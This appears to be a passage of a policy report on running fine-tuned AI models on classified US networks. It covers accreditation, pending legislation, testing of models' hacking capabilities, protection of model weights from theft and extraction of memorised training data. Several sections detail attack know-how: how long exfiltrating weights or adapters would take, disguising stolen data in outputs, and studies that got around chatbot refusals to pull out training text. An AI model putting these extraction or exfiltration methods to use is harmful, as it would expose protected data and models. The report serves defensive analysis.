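| October 2024 memorandum | Nobody since 5 June 2026; previously federal agencies | Yes |
| June 2026 memorandum | National security agencies | No |
| June 2026 executive order on new models | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily | No |
| Section 1512 | Defense Department | No |
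| Section 1513 | Defense Department, and its AI suppliers through procurement rules | Yes |
| Section 6601 | NSA, which must publish guidance; the guidance itself is advice | No |
| Section 6603 | Intelligence agencies | No |
| NSA's 2024 advice | Nobody | Yes |

### Bills for fiscal 2027

Congress has not finished the next round of laws. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee also included an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", which would speed up the security authorisation of models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense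 Bill After Marathon Markup*.

MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate's version would require the military services to use a single modernised form of the risk-management process. This would help vendors that now face different paperwork from each service. But in July the Senate failed to open debate on the bill, and on 17 November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described its future as uncertain.

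Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a separate bill before the Senate, would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to steal from or sabotage them. The section does not mention model weights, and it expressly bars the pilot from setting standards or requirements for AI development. Other sections would require agencies to tell Congress about novel uses of AI before deploying them and to review whether their access controls are adequate for AI agents, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

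Another Senate bill would count the theft of model weights as an incident for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The U.S. Congress has not enacted any of these bills yet.

### Testing new models before release

The government is also setting up a programme to test new commercial models, which is separate from accreditation. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how capable models are at hacking and other cyber operations. If a model exceeds a certain threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

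Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers have no choice about the designation (Breaking Defense, 2026). A company can refuse to hand over its model, but the NSA can still label it using a benchmark that the company cannot see or contest.

The testers measure what a model could do to other people's computers, while an authorising official decides whether a particular system can safely hold the government's secrets. A model that is bad at hacking could still leak reports from a badly secured server, and an agency may want a model that is very good at hacking. The NSA, for example, has experimented with using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting summarised by DiMolfetta.

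The White House said it had finished the framework on time but did not publish it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director described extensive talks with companies but did not say whether any had submitted a model.

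The programme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though the administration wants American ones adopted worldwide (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). An open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron could therefore reach a secret network without review under the programme, though it would still need accreditation.

Taking part may become less voluntary in practice. Campus Technology says the government can put pressure on developers through contracts, research funding and export controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it invoked export controls and told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, took this as a reminder that the government can command what companies now offer voluntarily. It also contrasted the secret American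 threshold with the EU's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 publicly set out when regulators may demand information about a model or evaluate it. That comparison applies to commercial models, since the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

The Commerce Department runs a separate voluntary programme through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that officials then told the centre to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, agencies will have less public evidence to compare when choosing a base model.

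In May the administration was also discussing a framework that would have put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing before federal, state and local governments deployed a model, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The framework would have made testing a requirement for deployment, but the June order did not include it. For now, whether a fork may run on a secret network depends on tests that agencies carry out or require themselves.

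### Is ordinary accreditation enough?

There is a reasonable case that the existing authorisation process is adequate for AI models. A model's weights are stored in files, and agencies have decades of experience protecting secret files on closed networks. Authorising officials can also ask for tests that aren't in any baseline, and the Pentagon already tests how new Claude models behave.

Most of the controls protect the system around the model. A vulnerability scanner looks for known flaws in software, so it would not detect weights that produce confident mistranslations. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the file since the vendor computed the hash, but not that the model was reliable when it arrived. In the Anthropic case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession helped Anthropic, but it also suggests that officials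 approve all such models without being able to see how they reach their answers.

Controls on documents have a similar limit. If the agency later fine-tunes its fork on reports from three compartments, the system will still block analysts from opening reports in compartments they cannot access, but it may let them question the model, which has learned from all three. If an answer revealed something from a forbidden compartment, the log would record an authorised request from an authorised user. Officials would also have to decide how to classify the new weights, because the ordinary rules for marking documents do not settle this.

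Ordinary accreditation therefore works best for an unchanged public model that uses retrieval, where the usual document permissions still apply. It works fairly well for a fork trained on invented examples, provided that someone tests the fork's behaviour. For a model trained on real secrets, the most important question is who may learn what the model has learned, and accreditation does not address it. Accreditation is also little guide to how well the weights are protected from a determined thief, which RAND, an American policy research organisation, rates on a separate scale of Security Levels.

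The government seems to accept that its existing rules need additions. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays to adapt its control catalogue to AI systems, and the June memorandum ordered baseline AI security practices a year later. Section 6603 goes furthest on behaviour, because its testing standards must cover safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. But the uses it lists, machine translation and recognising objects in images, are much narrower than what analysts ask of a general-purpose model. It is also harder to set a pass mark for summarising intelligence than for identifying a tank in an image.

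### Australia

Australia's process draws on the American risk-management framework. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, sets out six steps in its Information Security Manual. Staff define the system, choose controls, implement them, assess them, obtain authorisation and monitor the system. An agency's own senior official usually authorises systems up to Secret, while the directorate's head or a delegate authorises Top Secret ones.

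American agencies normally appoint their own authorising officials, even for Top Secret systems. The Australian arrangement makes it easier to apply one standard to every Top Secret fork, and may give the decision to people who know more about AI. It could also create a queue if many agencies want new models at once.

### Lessons from other industries

Private companies in other industries have had to protect things whose theft or misuse would harm the public. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They found that successful regimes had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less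 and left more gaps.

Accreditation puts an official in charge of the copy of a fork on a classified network, with the power to shut the system down. A baseline lists the requirements, and assessors check that the system meets them. The rules for the vendor's own copy are much less complete. The NSA's guidance offers recommendations without inspections or penalties. Section 1513 could supply the missing parts through contracts, but it does not say who would inspect a vendor's servers or what would happen to a vendor that failed an inspection.

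The study also recommends matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and involving the companies in writing them. Section 1513 follows this advice fairly closely. It calls for narrowly tailored rules, consultation with industry, and the strictest protection for the most capable systems.

Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways of governing AI developers. They expected mandatory standards for all high-risk developers to bring the most security and the heaviest burden, and self-regulation to bring the least of both. They rated industry certification closer to self-regulation and placed federal authorisation in the middle, because it would cover only developers that wanted government business, and strict rules might drive some of them away. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but their view of federal authorisation fits the government's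 position with forks quite well. The Pentagon can require a great deal of a vendor that wants a classified contract, but it has less influence over a company that would rather sell to the public, and that company may have the best base model.

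## Protecting the weights from theft

The usual scale for rating how well a site protects a model's weights is the set of Security Levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government information security specialists. They considered five settings in which a thief might find a model's weights, including on-premises deployment, where an organisation other than the developer runs the model independently, as an agency does with a fork.

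The researchers concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough hardware to run the model. A thief who has only the training data or code still has to pay for a training run, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4.

### Attackers and Security Levels

RAND grouped attackers into five classes by their resources and gave each class a matching Security Level (SL). A system reaches a level if it can probably stop that class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

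| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the organisation's own insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
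| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight independent layers |

The same country could carry out both SL4 attacks, which are standard operations, and SL5 attacks, which are top-priority ones. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A top-priority operation might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

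RAND also listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Several are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or finding a badly configured server. Others are specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers. The rest include breaking into a building, picking up stray electronic signals, corrupting a supplier, and bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. A strong defence against one method doesn't stop the others, so a thief can look for one the defender has neglected.

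The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about what would stop amateurs than about what would stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is still useful for comparing two sites, but a rating such as SL4 is not a measured property.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Intelligence agencies are part of that community, but a Top Secret network does not by itself provide SL5. Protection equivalent to Top Secret is one item on a long list of SL5 measures that also includes formally verified hardware and countermeasures against attackers who learn secrets from a machine's timing.

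### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed, though not all of them necessarily endorse every part. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It adds to the NIST catalogue of controls that agencies already use.

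Much of the draft adapts government practice for companies. The network has no outside connections. Every machine on it sits in a building constructed to a suitable subset of ICD 705, the rules for places that handle compartmented intelligence. The building has shielding against stray signals and interlocking doors that control entry. A private vetting scheme with five grades replaces security clearances. Only people with the highest grade may enter unescorted, and two of them must always be present.

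The draft's main addition is the weight enclave, a small isolated part of the network containing the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Hardware restricts how much data can leave the enclave. The AI chips inside must authenticate one another, encrypt the data they exchange and run only approved code. A classified network built to existing rules would have the walls, guards and vetted staff, but those rules don't specifically require an enclave or a limit on outgoing data scaled to the model's size.

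Thiergart and colleagues list open problems, including whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a capable state. An agency has an advantage on both points because it already has cleared staff and stronger, government-certified encryption devices.

### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

The companies that make the base models are some way below SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from mid-2026, put frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. It noted some progress towards SL4 at Anthropic, which allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforces that data limit in its network, while SL4 calls for a hardware limit.

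This is an outside analyst's estimate from public documents, and no company has published an independent audit against RAND's scale that would confirm or correct it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A vendor that has made no commitment could still have good security, but an agency would have to check that itself.

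### The main defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to keep few copies. RAND lists exploiting less secure copies as a method of attack because a thief who finds a forgotten backup can bypass the original's protections. Keeping few copies is harder with a government version because the vendor keeps its own version, a contractor may hold another, and each separate secret network normally needs a copy. The exchanges for sharing models between agencies, ordered in the June 2026 memorandum, could add more copies.

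An enclave protects each copy by keeping almost everyone away from it. In the draft standard, staff must test and sign all software before it runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Analysts elsewhere on the network send in questions and receive answers. But questions and updates still have to cross the enclave's boundary, and a flaw in the software that handles them could give an attacker a way in. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

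Two-person access means a second authorised person has to approve any sensitive action, such as copying the weights or changing their encryption keys. This helps a great deal against one disgruntled employee or one stolen password. It fails if two people collude, which is why NIST suggests rotating the pairs. It probably fails more often because the second person approves a request out of habit. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

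Encryption protects stored weights fairly well, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by sealing off the processor and the AI chip so that even the computer's operating system cannot read what is inside. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but it remains incomplete. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Access controls protect the memory, but someone who can physically tamper with the machine may be able to get around them.

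Confidential computing also requires every participating machine to support it, and it makes answers take roughly 10 to 20% longer. Jain and colleagues conclude that most models run without it. They propose scattering the weights around the chip's memory, so that a thief who copies the raw contents gets them in scrambled order. They acknowledge that this only makes theft harder and would not stop an attacker who had taken over the operating system.

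Some of these concerns are less serious on a classified site, where strangers cannot rent nearby machines as they can in a commercial cloud. A cleared technician would be best placed to tamper with the hardware.

A more ambitious solution is a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and runs the model but has no function for releasing the weights. Banks and governments already protect encryption keys in a similar way. RAND recommended developing such a device in 2024, and two years later it was still an aspiration. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth in importance among the field's priorities. Three of the researchers behind the paper work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from some of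 the recommendations. Even if the device is built, someone who altered the chip during manufacture could bypass its other protections.

Limits on outgoing data are the last line of defense. They work even if nobody notices the thief, and if hardware enforces them, they still work after an attacker has taken over all the software in the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought they were extremely effective and barely disrupted normal use, while others thought they were useless and disruptive. Which side is right depends largely on how much data the thief wants to take.

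### How long a theft would take

Suppose a fork has a trillion weights and stores each in two bytes, for a total of 2,000 gigabytes (GB). If the enclave lets out 1 GB a day and a thief uses all of it, copying the weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the thief could first compress the weights sixteenfold, the theft would take 125 days.

An adapter is far smaller, because it stores the changes to each large matrix as two thin ones. Take a square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16. The number of weights in the original matrix, divided by the number in the adapter, is

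16,384² ÷ (2 × 16 × 16,384) = 512

If the whole model consists of matrices like this one, and the adapter covers all of them at the same two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 3.9 GB. An attacker would need four days to copy it out.

The longer a theft takes, the more chances the defender has to catch the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving the defender a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day. The thief then finishes a theft of T days unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. The paper assumes that p is 0.1%. The table applies the formula to the example, with a second column for a defender who is ten times as likely to notice the theft on any given day.

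| What the thief takes | Days at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed, p = 0.1% | Chance of finishing unnoticed, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 TB | 2,000 | 14% | Almost none |
| Compressed weights, 125 GB | 125 | 88% | 28% |
| Adapter, 3.9 GB | 4 | 99.6% | 96% |

Better monitoring makes the full model much harder to steal but does little to protect the adapter. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and that other controls are necessary if it is not. A small adapter is not large enough to meet that assumption.

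Several assumptions in the example favour the thief. A real thief would have to share the connection with ordinary traffic and disguise the stolen data as answers. Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of the output can carry hidden data, which would make every time in the table ten times longer. Adapters can also be much larger than the one in the example. The rank-256 adapter that Thinking Machines Lab trained was nearly 9% of the size of its model, and at that proportion the theft would take about 175 days.

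A classified site can also set a much lower limit than 1 GB. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text contain about 30,000 bytes. If 3,000 analysts each receive ten pages a day, the enclave needs to send out only about 90 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take some 60 years and stealing the compressed ones nearly four, but stealing the adapter would still take only 43 days. Pictures and audio are much bulkier than text, so a site that wanted a low limit would benefit from running image and voice models on separate machines.

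A thief who steals an adapter also needs the matching base model. The thief must steal that too if it is closed, like Claude, but can download it if it is open, like Nvidia's Nemotron. An agency that adapts an open model should therefore protect the adapter as it would a small secret document, with encryption, a short access list and strict control of removable drives, rather than rely on a data limit.

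Merging the adapter into the full weights would force a thief to take a much larger file, but the agency would lose the separation between compartments. Merging would help less if the same server held a copy of the base model, because a thief could compare the two models.

### What the compression study measured

The sixteenfold figure comes from Brown and colleagues' January 2026 study. Engineers normally compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so the compressed version must still work well. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. The researchers therefore compressed models much more heavily than usual, replacing groups of weights with entries from a shared list of patterns, and then trained the decompressed models to recover the lost performance.

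Their best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, which they compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), about 0.01% of the amount used for its original training. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

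The result is impressive, but the paper's claim of no performance loss is overstated. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about fourteenfold compression, not sixteenfold. The repaired model was also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average error rising from 3.28 to 3.69. At 0.58 bits per weight, its MMLU score fell to 48.4%.

The larger Qwen2-7B did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5%. The researchers had repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so the comparison does not show that larger models are harder to compress. They suspect larger models are easier to compress, because the weights of Llama-3-70B changed little when compressed 160-fold, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. The abstract's claim of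 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" therefore goes well beyond what they measured.

Sixteenfold compression of a trillion-weight model is plausible but unproven. Fine-tuning the government's version may change the vendor's weights only slightly, and heavy compression might erase those changes while preserving the model's general knowledge. A thief might then end up with something closer to the vendor's base model than to the government's version. This is a guess, because Brown and colleagues tested general knowledge and text prediction, not skills added for a particular customer.

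The researchers also tried three defences. Training a small model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, worked less well than hoped because an attacker could undo part of the rearrangement. The most promising defence was a watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further fine-tuning, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

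A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it would be especially useful for government forks. If a stolen model appeared, the vendor and the agency could use the watermark to determine whose copy had leaked, which they would otherwise have good reason to dispute. Each marked copy would need its own hash because the watermark changes the weights.

### Is a classified site safer than the vendor's?

An agency's copy of a model on an air-gapped network is probably safer from remote hackers than the vendor's copy. A vendor has to let customers reach its models over the internet, and RAND judged that no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard methods and off-the-shelf products. An air gap removes the easiest route but not every route, since RAND includes access to air-gapped networks in its list of attack methods. The agency's staff are also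 better vetted than the vendor's. Thiergart and colleagues call their own vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that even this is enough.

Vetting has often failed to stop insiders, as past leaks from the NSA and the CIA show. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk everywhere. If a fork's weights contain no government secrets, agency staff could easily come to treat the file as ordinary software, although it may be worth more to a foreign state than most of the documents on the network.

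The agency's copy also increases the risk that the base model will be stolen, because the vendor still has its own copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor's copy has a 5% chance of theft in a given year and the agency's has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 5.95%, slightly higher than with the vendor's copy alone. An adapter trained on secret reports, however, should exist only at the agency, so its safety depends entirely on that site.

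Old software is another weakness of government networks. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the NSA's internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November 2026 during urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). AI had helped to find two critical flaws in PHP, and on 21 October the NSA and other agencies had told organisations to install the fixes immediately or disconnect the affected systems.

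Officials said there was no cyberattack, and there is no sign that any weights were in danger. But the incident shows that a secret network can run the same software as the public internet, with the same flaws, and that those flaws can be hard to fix. One intelligence official told CBS News that the volume and speed of updates can overwhelm ageing equipment. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a statement quoted in WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to repair many systems at once, including systems never built for that pace.

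### What Mythos found in classified systems

Senator Warner had made a more alarming statement on 11 June 2026, when he said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos had needed only hours, rather than weeks, to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. Warner gave as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

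An unnamed US official gave a more limited account on 23 June, in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together, and that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours. That did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

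The two accounts differ greatly, because finding a weakness in a system is not the same as using it to break in. Warner was relaying someone else's claim, in a speech arguing for mandatory testing of new models. Shashank Joshi, who quoted the remark in The Economist, later said that it should not be taken literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* adds that the work was an internal exercise by authorised testers, not an outside intrusion. The official's version is safer to rely on, though it too comes from a single anonymous source.

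Neither account names the systems or says whether any held model weights. It is also unclear whether the testers started outside the closed networks or already had access. If they started inside, the test reveals little about how well an air gap keeps people out, but it suggests that an insider or a spy with a similar model could get much further than before. Agencies can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, but the trouble in November suggests that repairing them may take longer than finding them.

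### The public record of theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's study, however, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, citing news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if theft means that an intruder took the weights, but a leak has much the same result for the owner.

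The known incidents of 2026 involved leaked information, exposed source code and unauthorised use of a model, rather than stolen weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three at Anthropic. In March, an error in a publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They could use the model, but the paper does not report that they obtained its weights.

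The contractor incident is the most relevant to government versions, which also depend on contractors and partner platforms. A thief with access through one of them might not need advanced hacking.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. If someone stole a government version of a model from a classified network, the government would have strong reasons to classify the theft too.

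## What secrets can be recovered from a fine-tuned model

Text used to fine-tune a fork can leak to a thief who copies the weights or to an analyst who asks the fork questions. Such leaks matter most when engineers have trained the fork on secrets, as Unit 8200 did and as the Pentagon has discussed doing. In September Vincent described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, a term that could apply whether or not the tuning data was secret.

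### How a model memorises text

A model predicts its training text mostly by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of an embassy cable. Sometimes it also memorises a passage, storing it closely enough that someone can later recover it. Extraction means recovering the passage through the model's answers. A failed extraction test does not prove that the passage is absent, because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

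Distinctive text is especially exposed. A model can predict most of "the minister will travel to Geneva on Tuesday" from ordinary English, but it can predict an agent's phone number correctly only by storing it from the reports that contain it.

A model is much more likely to store a detail that is repeated in its fine-tuning data. For *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned four small open models on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, to which they added 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the models the words that came just before each address or number and checked whether it appeared in the answer. The models rarely or never produced values that had appeared once. Llama 3.2 1B produced 16% of the values that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared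 ten times and 95% of those that had appeared twenty times.

The number of repetitions that made values recoverable varied widely between models. Of the values that appeared ten times, 88% could be recovered from Gemma 2 2B but almost none from Gemma 3 1B, where recovery reached 62% only for values that appeared fifty times. An agency therefore can't rely on a safe limit found by testing another model.

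The number of passes through the data also matters, because each pass trains the model on every report again. Noor and colleagues made three passes, so a phone number that appeared five times had fifteen chances to be learned. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and found near-perfect memorisation after 16 passes, whether the training set had 200 examples or 3,200. Extra passes also improved the models' reasoning more than extra examples did, so engineers have a good reason to make them.

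Larger models usually memorise more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 on a book that both had seen in training. The version with 70 billion weights had memorised most of the book, but most of it could not be extracted from the version with 8 billion. This is a problem for agencies, which want the largest models they can run.

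### What a cleared user could get by asking

Much like a customer of a commercial chatbot, a cleared user can send prompts but cannot access the weights. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that safety training in such chatbots hides memorised text without removing it. They made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style, after which it produced training text at 150 times its normal rate.

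Later products had more safeguards, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages from four of them. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied at once, but the researchers had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

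A government version would probably reproduce far less of a typical intelligence report than of Harry Potter, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, whereas a report might appear in the training data once. But reports follow standard formats, so an analyst could often guess how one begins. Vendors also train government versions to accept classified material, which may weaken the refusals that slowed the researchers down.

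The experiment with phone numbers is closer to an agency's situation, because it involved fine-tuning and an attacker who could only send prompts. But the attacker also had the exact words before each secret, which an analyst would often lack. The models had only 1 to 2 billion weights, so a frontier fork might memorise a number after fewer repetitions. An agency can log prompts and would probably notice thousands of strange ones, but it would be much less likely to notice one ordinary question that happened to reveal a secret.

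### What a thief with the weights could get

A thief can run a stolen fine-tuned model in private, with no log and no limit on attempts to extract secrets. The thief can also read the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, instead of waiting for it to output a memorized passage.

Cooper and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how well 14 open models had memorised 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability p that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

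p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, meaning it would appear at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

Passages almost never meet this threshold by chance, even though it may sound low. The researchers ran the same test on a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and other widely copied text, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

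The averages in this study were misleading because memorisation varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. An agency that tested its fork on a random sample of reports could get a similarly low average and miss a source file that the fork had memorised in full.

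Models also reproduced more text when prompted with longer openings. A spy service that already has part of a report, perhaps from an earlier leak, could therefore use a stolen fork to recover more of the rest.

The books came from the models' original training. The best evidence on fine-tuning data is *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which studied OLMo 2 13B because its makers had published the 939,000 examples used in one stage of fine-tuning. The researchers gave the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. They found almost no copied examples when they searched for nearly identical text. When they compared meanings instead, they found at least ten times as many, because the model often changed a few numbers or answer options and kept everything else.

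They then used about 930,000 of the recovered examples to fine-tune a smaller OLMo model. It scored 60.5% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for one fine-tuned on the real examples, but it did much worse on an instruction-following test (50% against 66%). A thief who stole a fork could probably rebuild much of the training set behind its special skills and use it to improve another model.

A model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also reproduced some of them word for word. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising, because reinforcement learning does not directly train the model to repeat the problems. An agency should not assume that it can safely use secret reports as prompts in this kind of training.

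The researchers could check the model's output against the published dataset, an advantage a thief would lack. If a stolen fork produced a cable naming an agent in Damascus, the thief could not easily tell whether it was memorised text or a fabrication. This gives a real agent only a little protection, because a hostile service can check the name against its own files.

### What a comparison with the base model reveals

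Someone who steals a fine-tuned model and also has the base model, whether downloaded or stolen, can see what fine-tuning changed. The changes can indicate the subject of the training data even when the model's answers do not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, to their originals. Each fine-tuned model had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers fed random web text to each fine-tuned model and its original, then took the numbers that each computed internally as it read (its activations) and subtracted one set from the other.

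The web text had nothing to do with baking, but the average difference still pointed to words such as "cake" and "culinary". When the researchers amplified this difference inside the fine-tuned model, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. They gave these clues to GPT-5, which could ask the models up to five questions. GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had no clues but could ask 50 questions. It got most of the specific details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the clues.

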